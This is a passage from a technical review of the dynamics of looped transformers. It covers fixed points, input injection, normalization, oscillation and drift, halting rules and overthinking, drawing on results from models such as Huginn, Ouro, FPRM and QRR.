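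The matrix A can remain stable even when it is trained without constraints. Blayney and colleagues measured spectral radii of 0.45 to 0.52 in three retrofitted models. Standard random initialization helps, because the eigenvalues of a large random matrix fill a disc whose radius is the standard deviation of the entries times the square root of the matrix's width. That radius is about 0.82 for W₁ under the common Xavier scheme.

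### Loops that receive the input only once

Labovich argues that a loop that uses the input only as its starting state almost always has isolated fixed points. These are the zeros of g(h) = f(h) − h, whose Jacobian is J − I, where J is the Jacobian of f. If J − I is invertible at a fixed point, g has no other zero nearby. The matrix is invertible unless J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, and Labovich proves that, under certain assumptions, almost no choice of weights produces such an eigenvalue. Because isolated points in a finite-dimensional space are countable, the loop then has at most countably many fixed points, and only finitely many if normalization keeps the state within bounds.

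The input can then only select one of these points. The Hopfield update tanh(2ξ) from the second section settles near 0.96 from every positive start and near −0.96 from every negative one. Input injection lets the fixed point vary continuously with the input, as in the update ½h + x, which settles at 2x.

Labovich's proof assumes that f is smooth. This excludes ReLU but allows its smooth alternative GELU, as well as normalization with a small constant in the denominator. The proof also assumes that small changes to the state and the weights together can move g in any direction at a fixed point. For a linear map on a single vector, a trainable bias is enough to satisfy this assumption. For a linear map on a sequence, Labovich proves that the assumption holds when the tokens are linearly independent, so the number of tokens cannot exceed the width of the state. The assumption is plausible for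 transformers, but nobody has proved it for them.

Even if the assumptions hold, the conclusion is weaker than it may seem. There are only finitely many Sudoku puzzles, so a loop with enough isolated fixed points could have a separate one for each. The theorem also implies little about short loops. The update 0.999h has a single fixed point, 0, but after 100 loops h retains about 90% of its starting value.

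A more serious obstacle may be that a loop without injection is hard to train. The derivative of its final state with respect to the input shrinks exponentially as the state converges to a stable fixed point, so the gradient carries little information about how to improve the input's encoding. With injection, the derivative approaches (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x, which need not be zero.

Labovich trained single-layer loops on chess, Sudoku and prefix sums with at most 30 iterations, then ran them for 500 iterations on harder problems. The chess task was to find the best move, and the test used higher-rated puzzles. The harder Sudoku puzzles required more backtracking from a conventional solver. Prefix sums, the task from the previous section, requires tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd, with 32 bits in training and 512 in the test. The table gives the accuracy of the best configuration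 of each kind, averaged over ten runs. Outer normalization means normalizing the residual stream after each addition, or replacing the addition with a gated update.

| Model | Hard chess | Hard Sudoku | Long prefix sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop without injection | 17.2% | 8.5% | 0% |
| Loop with injection only | 36.8% | 21.3% | 95.6% |
| Loop with injection and outer normalization | 41.3% | 34.7% | 99.9% |
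| 15 separate layers | 40.5% | 0.2% | – |

Injection made a large difference on every task. In chess, the best loop did about as well as 15 separate layers, which had more than ten times as many parameters. On 32-bit prefix sums, loops without injection reached up to 95%, but solved none of the 512-bit sequences. Labovich argues that a longer sequence has a state of higher dimension and therefore different fixed points, so learning to select among the old ones does not help. These results support the importance of injection but do not test the countability theorem directly, because Labovich did not count the fixed points of the trained loops.

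Blayney and colleagues tested the effect of architecture before training by running 12-layer loops with random weights under several arrangements of normalization. None was stable without injection. Adding it made most of them approach a fixed point, but Ouro's arrangement remained unstable. The state of one unstable model grew without limit, as in the third section's example of repeatedly adding the same vector, but the model appeared to settle when they compared only the directions of its states.

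Where the input enters also affects whether the loop settles. In Huginn and the retrofitted models, W₁ multiplies the whole old state, so a small W₁ shrinks every disturbance before the sublayers act. Labovich also tried supplying the input only to the sublayers and leaving the old state on the residual path. The Jacobian of each sublayer step is then the identity plus a correction, and the corrections must cancel part of the identity in every direction for the state to settle. Without outer normalization, Sudoku models of this kind settled on none of the five inputs Labovich checked in any of the four configurations. Models that mixed the input into the stream settled on three to five of them.

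### How normalization lowers the gain

LayerNorm, a common form of normalization, subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. It gives the same output for (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30), so a disturbance of a given size has only a tenth of the effect on the larger vector. Buehlmaier measured how this affects a whole block with random weights. The block's gain, the operator norm of its Jacobian without the retained old state, ranged from 981 down to 0.24. The gain times the smallest standard deviation of any token was always between 2.2 and 4.2, so the gain was roughly inversely proportional to that standard deviation.

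Let c be the fraction of the old state that Buehlmaier's loop keeps, and f the block's output. At a fixed point h = ch + f, so h = f/(1 − c). Normalization keeps the size of f roughly constant, so a larger c gives a larger settled state and a lower gain. In the measured models, the gain at the fixed point was about 2.5(1 − c). The operator norm of the whole update can therefore be at most about

c + 2.5(1 − c) = 2.5 − 1.5c.

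This bound is 2.05 for c = 0.3 and 1.15 for c = 0.9. It approaches 1 as c approaches 1 but never falls below 1, so it cannot prove that the update is a contraction. The actual operator norms were also above 1. As the first section explained, the models that settled did so because their spectral radius was below 1. Buehlmaier measured the low spectral radius, and the lower gain alone does not guarantee it.

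Keeping more of the old state also slows convergence. Since LayerNorm subtracts the mean, adding the same number to all of a token's coordinates does not change the block's output. Such a disturbance shrinks by exactly the factor c per loop, so the spectral radius cannot be below c. At c = 0.95, the spectral radius averaged 0.99. But keeping very little can cause problems in training. A small model trained with random loop counts learned a copying task when c was 0.5 but not when it was 0.02 or 0.

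Outer normalization lowers the gain more directly, because its own Jacobian multiplies that of the rest of the loop. In Labovich's Sudoku models with this normalization, the spectral radius at settled states was between 0.89 and 0.96. Removing the normalization's factors from the calculation at the same states raised it to between 4 and 2,130. (A model trained without the normalization would have different weights, so these figures do not predict how it would behave.)

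### Three models that settle and one that drifts

Blayney and colleagues ran the four language models for 128 loops on 256 school mathematics problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its state at the last loop. Huginn, the retrofitted Llama and Parcae came close to their final states within a few loops, while Ouro kept drifting. The early drop in distance is the evidence for a fixed point, because the distance at loop 128 is zero in any model, where each final state is compared with itself.

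Ouro ran only four loops in training, so most of its drift occurred at loop counts far beyond that. The low number of training loops probably doesn't fully explain the drift, since Parcae averaged only eight. Ouro also lacks injection and uses the normalization arrangement that was unstable with random weights. The four models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate one cause.

Huang and colleagues cite a different experiment that supports the same conclusion. When a looped model generates text, it stores keys and values for every earlier token from every loop. If the states have settled, the keys and values from the last loop should work for all loops. This substitution barely changed Huginn's accuracy on the same type of mathematics problem, but Ouro's accuracy collapsed even at its usual four loops.

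A loop with several layers can settle even though the state still changes from layer to layer. Let S be one pass through all the layers, and suppose S(z) = z. Layer 1 turns z into z₁, and the remaining layers turn z₁ back into z. The next pass starts from z again, so each layer's output stays the same from pass to pass. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point.

The alternating gradient steps in the second section are an example. Once they settle, the state moves between 2/3 and 4/3 within every loop but always ends at 4/3. If the state oscillated from one loop to the next, its value at the end of each loop would alternate. To distinguish the two cases, we have to compare the same layer in successive loops.

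The attention patterns settle as the states do. Blayney and colleagues prove that if a layer's inputs stay bounded, its attention weights change by at most a constant times the change in its input. They also found that some layers in a loop spread attention over many tokens while others concentrate it on a few, and that this sequence repeats in every loop. In Ouro, Parcae and the retrofitted models, the sequence resembles the one in comparable ordinary transformers.

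Therefore, not every layer in a loop has to bring the state closer to an answer. In Ouro, the logit lens readout improves towards the end of a loop, but the early layers of the next loop move the state away from a readable prediction again. The state can still improve from one loop to the next. The accuracy of a simple classifier that answered science questions from Huginn's states rose sharply over about the first ten loops, then levelled off.

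### Tokens that settle at different depths

Tokens in the same text can take different numbers of loops to settle. Huang and colleagues define a token's convergence depth as the first loop from which every loop changes its state by less than 2%. In Huginn, this depth correlated only weakly with the token's position (rank correlation 0.14), and some later tokens settled before earlier ones.

A later token's changes can fall below 2% before those of the earlier tokens that influence it, if it gives them little weight. It cannot stop changing completely while they are still changing. The variation also fits Buehlmaier's result, described in the first section, that each token contributes its own eigenvalues and so can converge at its own rate. As that section also explained, a slowly converging state can change little per loop and still be far from its fixed point.

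### Why a stable linear part is not enough

Buehlmaier proves that if every entry of a diagonal A has absolute value below 1 and normalization limits what the sublayers can add, the state stays bounded and at least one fixed point exists. The proof does not show that the state converges to a fixed point. Near a fixed point, the Jacobian is A plus the Jacobian of R, and R can make a stable linear part unstable. For example, the update 0.5h − 2 tanh(h) has a linear multiplier of 0.5, but its full multiplier at the fixed point 0 is −1.5. The state ends up alternating between about 1.03 and −1.03. The random models from the first section that never settled in Buehlmaier's test also had a stable linear part.

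R can also stabilize an unstable linear part. The update 1.2h − 0.5 tanh(h) has a full multiplier of 0.7 at 0, so it converges from small starting values, although it grows without limit from values above about 2.5. Convergence requires a spectral radius of A below 1 only in the system without R, although Blayney and colleagues describe this condition as necessary. One of Labovich's Sudoku models without outer normalization settled on four of five inputs even though the spectral radius of W₁ was 1.06. Another model, with outer normalization, settled on four of five with a spectral radius of 3.90.

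The constraint in Parcae is therefore best understood as protection against the explosive growth that ruined the baseline's training. Among the choices that help a loop settle, input injection has the strongest support, with evidence from both random and trained models. Mixing the input into the residual stream and normalizing that stream also help, although Ouro's arrangement shows that not every form of normalization does. Training with random loop counts and short backpropagation makes the model more likely to give similar results when it runs for longer.

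Settling did not ensure correct answers in Labovich's Sudoku models. The model whose W₁ had a spectral radius of 1.06 solved none of the hard puzzles. The most accurate model in the comparison solved 37% of them, yet its state settled for only two of the five inputs.

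## Oscillation, drift and slow convergence in looped models

The state of a looped model that has not settled may still move in an orderly way. It can circle a point, jump from one side of it to the other, drift in one direction, or approach a point so slowly that the loop ends before it arrives. For this reason, *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) counts small recurrent sets as well as fixed points among a looped model's attractors. In the cyclic fixed points of Blayney and colleagues, by contrast, each layer's output is the same in every loop. Oscillation, drift and slow convergence affect when a loop should stop, and they are also evidence about whether its updates could be optimization steps.

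### Orbits and drifts in language models

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn and tracked the states of individual tokens on a few example texts, plotting them along the six directions in which they varied most. Many states converged. Others fell into orbits, including the state for the token "3" in a school mathematics question about a three-egg omelette. The state for the word "wrong" drifted in one direction, which the model could use to count iterations. The same orbits and drifts appeared from different starting states, although the training objective did not require them.

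Such plots cannot show that an orbit lasts, because a state that spirals inwards very slowly looks much the same over a few dozen iterations. Geiping and colleagues and Blayney and colleagues both measured each state's distance from the state after 128 iterations, which can also mislead. If a state circles forever at radius 1, that distance varies between 0 and 2. If it drifts at constant speed, the distance falls steadily to zero, as if the state were converging. Small orbits that begin early would fit both the plots and the finding that Huginn comes close to its final states within a few loops.

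In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) compared consecutive steps in a 12-layer language model similar to GPT-2, in which layer 4, layers 5 and 6 together, and layer 7 each form a separate loop. The steps shrank rapidly, typically within 5 to 10 iterations. Late in training, the cosine between consecutive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, or a turn of 50 to 60 degrees. Orthogonal steps would have a cosine of 0, so these steps were still partly aligned, although Pappone and colleagues call them increasingly orthogonal.

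A steady approach along one direction gives a cosine of 1, and alternation gives −1. Near a fixed point, if the slowest component has a single real multiplier, the cosine eventually approaches one of these values, so a token whose cosine stays near 0.6 is probably rotating. But the reported values are averages over tokens, and a mixture of 80% steady and 20% alternating tokens would also average 0.6.

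Rotation matters when choosing a halting rule, which decides when a loop stops. A simple rule stops the loop when the latest step is short. Pappone and colleagues argue that this rule can fail on a spiral, where the step length levels off while the direction keeps changing. Their rule stops the loop when the difference between consecutive steps is below a threshold twice in a row. Raising that threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds and hardly changed perplexity, whereas the step-length rule reduced quality at high thresholds.

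Part of this advantage may come from the new rule being stricter. When two steps of equal length differ in direction by 60 degrees, their difference is as long as either step. Both rules then measure the same length, but the new one requires it to be small twice. The new rule also has a weakness. It would stop the loop while the state was still drifting at constant velocity, because the difference between steps would be zero.

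### Small models that solve Sudoku

Researchers have measured these motions more precisely in small models that solve puzzles. Sudoku-Extreme is a collection of very hard 9 × 9 Sudoku puzzles, each with one solution. The usual training set has 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 altered copies of each, and the test set has 422,786 puzzles. An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

Wang and colleagues introduced this benchmark in 2025 with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters and solved 55.0% of the test puzzles. HRM updates a fast state several times for each update of a slow state, and decodes its answer from the slow one. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, treat each pass through the fast and slow modules as a single update of one combined state, so HRM can still be described in terms of fixed points.

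Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). One two-layer network performs both kinds of update on a reasoning state z and an answer state y:

z_next = f(x + y + z), repeated several times

y_next = f(y + z)

The puzzle x appears only in the update of z, so its presence or absence determines which of the two tasks the network performs. In the version of TRM with an MLP across the cells instead of attention, using one network for both tasks halved the parameters and raised the share of puzzles solved from 82.4% to 87.4%.

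The Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), from *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, has a single state and a single loop. It stops when the fixed-point error, relative to the size of the state, falls below 0.1. With 7 million parameters, its published accuracy is 94.2%, but it could apply its block up to 35,000 times per puzzle. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) retrained FPRM with about a hundredth of that limit and reached an accuracy of at most about 71%.

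Slow change can also be useful. Glass and colleagues built a model that updates each coordinate to a weighted average of its old and new values. This is the damped update from the first section, but each coordinate has its own fixed weight on the old value, ranging from 0 to 48/49. The model decodes its answer only from the slower half of the coordinates. It solved 91.2% of the puzzles, compared with 55.0% without averaging. The model without averaging still solved 99.3% of its training puzzles, so the averaging mainly prevented overfitting.

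### Alternation, spirals and damping

*Fixed-Point Reasoners* reports that on some inputs FPRM's state stays within a small region without converging. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, examined the motion near fixed points that decode to the correct solution. They found these points with Anderson acceleration, calculated the Jacobian at each, and kept those where the slowest component oscillates, meaning its eigenvalue is negative or one of a complex pair.

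In FPRM, the median angle of this eigenvalue was 179.7 degrees, so the state jumps from one side of the fixed point to the other at almost every iteration. In HRM, the median was 3.9 degrees, so the state spirals slowly towards the fixed point. A full turn at that angle takes about 92 steps, and HRM typically settled before completing one.

As the first section explained, damping can remove alternation but slows a steady approach. It has much the same effect on a slow spiral as on a steady approach. The table shows how halving each update (η = 0.5) affects components that would otherwise shrink by 2% per step.

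| Motion | Factor per step, undamped | Factor per step, damped |
|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Spiral of 3.9 degrees per step | 0.98 | 0.989 |
| Steady approach | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Averaging the old and new states nearly removes the alternation in one step, because the two states lie on opposite sides of the fixed point and their average is close to it. This damping therefore suits FPRM but would probably slow HRM down.

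FPRM reduces η whenever its fixed-point error has not improved for a set number of iterations. In an experiment with three runs per setting, models trained and tested with damping solved 90.3% of the puzzles on average, compared with 87.2% for models that never used damping and 83.8% for models that used it only at test time. The standard deviations within settings were 1.4 to 3.9 points, so the differences are suggestive at best.

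### How one slow component delays the others

Park and Rusch wanted to know whether the oscillation delays the rest of the state. Near a fixed point, write u for the oscillating component and e for everything else in the displacement from the fixed point. Then approximately

u_next = Su

e_next = Ae + Bu

Here u affects e, but e does not affect u. One can always choose u in this way, by using the directions of the transposed Jacobian that belong to the chosen eigenvalues. If S and A have no eigenvalue in common, there is a matrix P with PS − AP = B, and after t steps

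e_t = Aᵗ(e₀ − Pu₀) + PSᵗu₀

The first term fades at the natural rate of e, while the second fades only as fast as u. Park and Rusch prove that if u shrinks by a factor of r per step, the spectral radius of A is below r, and B is not zero, then e also eventually shrinks by only a factor of r per step, so it never settles if r = 1.

Suppose u_next = −0.9u and e_next = 0.5e + 0.7u, with both starting at 1. |e| takes 38 steps to fall below 0.01, compared with 7 if u were zero, because e soon becomes almost exactly −u/2 and then shrinks only as fast as u. Halving the initial value of u reduces the 38 steps only to 31.

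This argument does not require an oscillation. A component that approaches steadily with a multiplier of 0.9 would delay e just as much, and Park and Rusch note that their decomposition applies to any component. Experiments were needed to test whether the linear approximation describes trained models and how much delay the models' oscillations cause.

To find out, they let each model run until its state was close to a solution. They then set u to half its value or to zero, left e unchanged, and let the trained model continue as usual. In both FPRM and HRM, how e then moved and the time saved closely matched the predictions from the Jacobian. Removing u did not change FPRM's decoded answer.

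Factoring out the oscillation reduced the settling time from 218 to 162 layer evaluations in FPRM (109 to 81 iterations of its two layers) and from 768 to 672 in HRM. This is good evidence that the oscillation causes part of the delay. Most of the delay remains, so other components must be nearly as slow. Park and Rusch kept only fixed points with a slow oscillation, so these reductions do not apply to every puzzle.

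### Removing the oscillation too early

Suppressing the oscillation in FPRM too early lowered accuracy, which suggests that the oscillation does more than waste time. Park and Rusch estimated the alternating direction from recent steps, then halved the component of every later step along it. When they began before the decoded answer had stabilized, final accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points. Removing a similar amount of motion along a non-oscillating direction lowered it by 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. When they began the suppression after the answer had stabilized, accuracy did not change.

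The alternation thus seems to help the model find the answer but not keep it. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.6 points to a loss of 13.1 points. Park and Rusch also took the direction they suppressed from recent steps rather than from the Jacobian at the solution, so the early alternation may not be the component that later delays convergence.

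### Halting when only a rotation remains

Park and Rusch's remedy, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), allows oscillations but keeps one kind of motion from affecting the answer. It groups the numbers in each token's state into pairs and treats each pair (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. Multiplying all of a token's complex numbers by the same factor of modulus 1 rotates every pair by the same angle. Park and Rusch designed the block so that rotating each token's current state by any angle, which can differ between tokens, rotates that token's next state by the same angle and leaves the decoded answer unchanged.

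QRR therefore treats states that differ only by such rotations as the same state. (Mathematicians call the resulting set of states a quotient, hence the name.) Its halting rule finds the rotation of the current state z that best matches the next state, and measures the remaining difference:

error = min ‖f(z; x) − rotated z‖ / ‖z‖

If a state rotates by 30 degrees at every iteration and does not otherwise change, its ordinary relative error stays at about 0.52, while QRR's error is zero. A rule that stops the loop when the ordinary error falls below 0.1 would therefore never stop it.

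FPRM's alternation reverses the displacement from a fixed point, whereas QRR's symmetry rotates the whole state around zero. Park and Rusch find that QRR still has oscillating components that can affect its answer, and they do not claim that its symmetry absorbs the oscillations of other models. They also find that QRR's slowest component is less isolated from the rest than FPRM's. Removing that component shortened QRR's settling time only from 138 to 130 layer evaluations.

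The table compares the halting rules on Sudoku-Extreme and on mazes with a single solution. A false halt is a run that stops with a wrong answer.

| Task and model | Runs that halted | Median iterations to halt | False halts among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, FPRM | 100.0% | 122 | 8.9% |
| Sudoku, QRR | 98.0% | 27 | 0.1% |
| Mazes, FPRM | 96.4% | 36 | 1.8% |
| Mazes, QRR | 98.0% | 42 | 1.5% |

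On Sudoku, QRR solved 97.9% of the puzzles, so almost all of its errors were among the 2% of runs that had not halted after 35,000 iterations. A user could therefore treat failure to halt as a warning of an error. FPRM's halting can't be used this way because it also halts on the puzzles it gets wrong. A model can halt on a wrong answer because its state settles near a wrong fixed point, as *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) describes for TRM. FPRM may also halt on wrong answers because it can stop when its damping factor becomes very small, even if the fixed-point error is still large.

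On mazes, the two models have similar rates of false halts. Park and Rusch chose QRR's error threshold separately for each task, 0.03 for Sudoku and 0.15 for these mazes, so the stricter threshold may explain some of the advantage on Sudoku. Unlike FPRM, QRR also carries momentum from one iteration to the next. Without momentum, QRR's accuracy fell to 87.8% and fewer runs halted, but false halts stayed at 0.1%. When Park and Rusch added momentum to FPRM's ordinary block, 23% of the runs ended in false halts. The symmetry therefore seems to matter more than momentum for avoiding false halts. It has to apply to each token separately, because with one shared angle for all tokens, the model solved 91.3% of the puzzles but never halted.

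Designers can also monitor the model's output to avoid waiting for state changes that don't affect it. *Looped Actor* (2026) adapts FPRM to stop when its output probabilities stop changing. Pappone and colleagues tested a similar rule in their language model and found that it preserved quality but was slower, because each check requires computing probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

### Fifteen networks with perfect accuracy

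Training the same architecture on the same task can produce networks whose states move differently. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained fifteen tiny looped transformers with a state of 16 numbers. One input token carries a number h, and the network must decide whether h is positive or negative. In some trials, h disappears partway through, so the network has to remember its decision. Kim varied how often this happened, using five frequencies and training three networks from different random initializations at each. All the networks answered every test example correctly.

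A network can remember a decision by having two stable fixed points, one for each answer. As the evidence for one answer grows, the fixed point for the other should eventually stop attracting the state. Kim gradually increased h to see how this happened.

In some networks it happened through a fold, in which the stable fixed point meets an unstable one and both disappear. Near a fold, the motion along the critical direction is approximately

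u_next = u + gε + bu²

where ε is the distance in h beyond the fold, and g and b are constants of the trained network. Let g = b = 1. At ε = −0.01, there is a stable fixed point at −0.1, with multiplier 0.8, and an unstable one at 0.1, with multiplier 1.2. They merge at ε = 0. At ε = 0.01, neither exists, but the update near u = 0 is still so small that a state starting there needs about 16 iterations to get away. At ε = 0.0001, it needs about 157.

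In general, this escape time is approximately (π/2)/√(gbε). Kim calculated g and b from the derivatives of seven trained networks with a fold and predicted their escape times to within a few percent. He also tested a prediction that does not depend on g or b. The escape time at a small distance beyond the fold, multiplied by (1 − the multiplier) at the same distance before it, should be close to π. This product is 15.7 × 0.2 = 3.14 in the example and averaged 3.146 in the trained networks.

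The formula also predicts how many problems take a long time. An escape takes more than N iterations only if ε is less than a constant divided by N². If the problems are spread evenly over small values of ε, the fraction still unsolved after N iterations is proportional to N⁻². A problem still unsolved after N iterations needs, on average, about N more. Kim ran 84,000 problems on the seven networks and estimated exponents of about −2.1, compared with the predicted −2.

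Slow problems of this kind can occur even if the model converges exponentially on each problem, because the N⁻² law describes how solving times vary between problems. A model can therefore converge quickly on most inputs and still leave a few unfinished at almost any iteration limit.

Another network went through a Neimark–Sacker transition. Its fixed point remained, but a complex pair of eigenvalues reached modulus 1 as h increased, and nearby states began to spiral away from the fixed point. At the transition, the eigenvalues were 0.9886 ± 0.1504i, which corresponds to one turn in about 42 iterations. For slightly larger h, the state kept moving within a bounded region around the fixed point. It escaped only when h was about 29% above the transition, and the solving times did not follow the fold's law.

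In other networks, the wrong fixed point survived over the whole range of h that Kim tested, or there was only one stable fixed point from the start. The outcome depended mainly on the random initialization. Of ten networks trained on the same version of the task, five had a fold, one had a Neimark–Sacker transition, one kept its wrong fixed point, and three had a single stable fixed point. Eight of the ten had reached their final type by training step 250, and the loss fell by a further factor of 4 to 24 after the type was established. Accuracy on the task therefore can't be used to tell which type a network has or how its solving times will behave.

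None of Kim's networks came close to alternating as FPRM does, which requires an eigenvalue near −1. This may be because Kim's blocks retain more of the old state. They carry about 90% of it past the sublayers, so the sublayers would have to contribute about −1.9 in some direction to produce an eigenvalue of −1. FPRM carries only about 8% at initialization, so a contribution of about −1.1 is enough.

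### What each motion implies about optimization

These experiments did not test whether the updates are optimization steps, so the following is inference from the shape of the motions.

Alternation is consistent with gradient descent whose step is too large. In the quadratic example of the first section, a multiplier of −0.98 means the step is 1.98 times as long as the one that would reach the minimum. But any update that overcorrects an error alternates, whether or not it follows a gradient. The angles measured in FPRM are evidence against plain gradient descent, which has a symmetric Jacobian and therefore only real eigenvalues. An alternating component would then have an angle of exactly 180 degrees. The median was 179.7 degrees, so at least half of the measured solutions had complex pairs of eigenvalues. FPRM's block could still combine gradient steps on different functions, as the second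 section explained.

A spiral such as HRM's rules out plain gradient descent on a single function of the whole state, but leaves several explanations:

- Momentum can produce it. With β = 0.96, gradient descent gives a spiral of 3.9 degrees per step in a direction where the step size times the curvature is about 0.005.
- Two coupled states can produce it while each follows a gradient of its own. If a moves down the slope of the product ab while b moves up it, with step size 0.068, the pair also turns by 3.9 degrees per step. It slowly moves outwards unless both variables also decay. HRM has two states that influence each other, although nobody designed them to pursue opposing objectives.
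- The update may not follow the gradient of any function. Kim's networks have a single state and no built-in momentum, and he traces their rotation to products of learned weight matrices.

Drift is even less specific, since it occurs both in gradient descent on a function that slopes downwards forever and in a counter that adds the same vector at each iteration. We would expect a fold from gradient descent on a landscape that loses a local minimum, but folds also occur in updates with no such landscape. Some of Kim's fold networks had complex eigenvalues at their resting state, so a fold does not imply that the rest of the update is a gradient step.

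A designer who wants to be confident that a loop minimizes a scalar can build the loop to do so. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) does this by replacing the unconstrained update of models like TRM with gradient descent on a learned energy function. The updates in HRM, FPRM and Huginn are not constrained to minimize an energy function.

### From puzzle solvers to language models

The measurements in language models are much less detailed than those in puzzle solvers. Geiping and colleagues looked at a few examples, and Pappone and colleagues averaged over tokens in one small model. Park and Rusch's intervention and Kim's classification covered only puzzle solvers and tiny decision networks. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* says that FPRM's results come from algorithmic tasks and may not carry over to natural language.

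Language models also run far fewer iterations. A component that is multiplied by 0.98 in each loop still has 52% of its initial size after 32 loops, Huginn's average in training. Such a component delays a puzzle solver that waits for convergence, but in a language model with a fixed number of loops, it would remain in the state used to predict the next token.

The mathematics of Park and Rusch's theorem applies to language models, at least near a fixed point, with an earlier token as u and a later token as e. The previous section noted that a token cannot stop changing while earlier tokens that influence it are still changing. The theorem adds that the later token will generally settle no faster than the slowest of those earlier tokens. One could test this in Huginn by holding an orbiting token fixed and measuring whether the tokens after it settle sooner.

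As another test, Kim proposes recording how many iterations a large looped model needs on each problem and checking for the N⁻² tail. If the tail exists, raising the loop limit would keep reducing the number of unfinished problems, but more and more slowly.

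## Extra iterations, wrong fixed points and unreliable answers

Many looped models improve for a while as they run more loops. Some then move away from a correct answer, while others settle on a wrong one, so extra computing time doesn't always improve accuracy. Running fewer loops can prevent the first failure but not the second.

### Overthinking

Overthinking is a loss of accuracy that occurs when a model runs more iterations than it needs. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) gave the first clear demonstration in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. Earlier looped networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes could solve 13 × 13 mazes, but their outputs degenerated when the networks ran for many more iterations.

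This can happen because training for a fixed number of iterations does not constrain what later iterations do, as with the learned sparse-coding network in the second section.

Bansal and colleagues added input injection, which they call recall, and a new training procedure. Recall keeps the problem available to the network as its state becomes distorted. In training, the network runs for a random number of iterations without recording gradients, then continues for another random number, and the loss depends on the final answer. The block therefore has to improve whatever partial solution it receives and cannot rely on counting iterations. With both changes, networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 59 × 59 and 201 × 201 mazes by running for more iterations.

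### Language models beyond their training depth

Ouro, which has no input injection and was trained with four loops, shows overthinking clearly. In *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested it on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and WinoGrande, a common-sense test with two options per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

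| Model and test | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, TriviaQA | 44.0 | 35.8 | 16.7 |
| Ouro-2.6B, TriviaQA | 53.1 | 48.9 | 35.6 |
| Ouro-1.4B, WinoGrande | 71.8 | 69.4 | 65.6 |
| Ouro-2.6B, WinoGrande | 76.1 | 75.0 | 72.2 |

Extra loops did the most damage when the model had to write a long answer. On school mathematics problems, accuracy at 16 loops was 93.4% lower than at eight. Even a small chance of error per token adds up over a long text. If each token had a 1% chance of ruining the solution, a 200-token solution would have only a 13% chance of avoiding such an error.

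Liu and colleagues suggest two causes: the first loop may change the state so much that it moves into a wrong region and cannot get back, or later loops may slowly push a correct state away from its answer. Their plots of token states from three problems illustrate both possibilities but are weak evidence for either. A large first step is not necessarily a fault, because a state that halves its distance to a correct fixed point in every loop covers half the original distance in the first.

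To try to fix the problem, they left the model's weights unchanged and added small networks that adjust each token's update. One multiplies the update by a factor between 0 and 2 that depends on the loop and the token, and another corrects the update's direction. The next table shows Ouro-1.4B's accuracy on the school mathematics problems.

| Added networks | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
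|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step length only | 45.6 | 44.4 | 42.8 | 40.4 |
| Direction only | 50.7 | 54.1 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 72.1 | 72.3 | 72.2 | 73.0 |

Correcting only the direction did not stop the collapse. Controlling only the length mostly prevented it but left accuracy low. With both, accuracy stayed level up to 32 loops, twice the maximum in training. But the loops after the fourth added less than one point, so stopping at four would have been almost as accurate and used much less computation.

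### Penalizing the spectral radius

A more direct remedy is to train the model so that its state settles. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained small looped models on four-digit addition, with four iterations and no input injection. When they normalized only the inputs or outputs of the sublayers, the state kept growing and accuracy eventually collapsed. When they normalized the residual stream itself, the state stayed bounded but settled at values that decoded to wrong sums.

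The STARS method combines random loop counts with a penalty on the spectral radius of the Jacobian J. Computing the eigenvalues would take too much computation, so STARS estimates the radius by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by J and rescales it to length 1. This turns the vector towards the direction with the largest eigenvalue. STARS starts from a random vector, performs one such step to get v, and adds a multiple of ‖Jv‖² to the loss.

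One step of power iteration can give a poor estimate of the spectral radius. For the matrix M of the first section, with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5), one step from (0, 1) gives, after normalization, a vector v with ‖Mv‖ = 0.99, although the spectral radius is 0.5. The penalty therefore also discourages some temporary growth. It applies at the states the model visits during training, which may not be near a fixed point.

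STARS kept accuracy on addition at 100% for every number of loops tested. It helped Ouro-1.4B less, judging by averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| With ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |
| With STARS | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 |

STARS raised peak accuracy and roughly halved the drop seen after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy still fell by almost nine points between four and eight loops, even though training had sampled loop counts from 1 to 16. The penalty may have been too weak to make the state settle, or the state may have settled on wrong answers. Measuring the fixed-point error at eight loops could show which happened, which benchmark scores alone cannot show. Liu and colleagues also report that STARS loses accuracy on tasks unlike its training data.

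### Answers that break under extra computation

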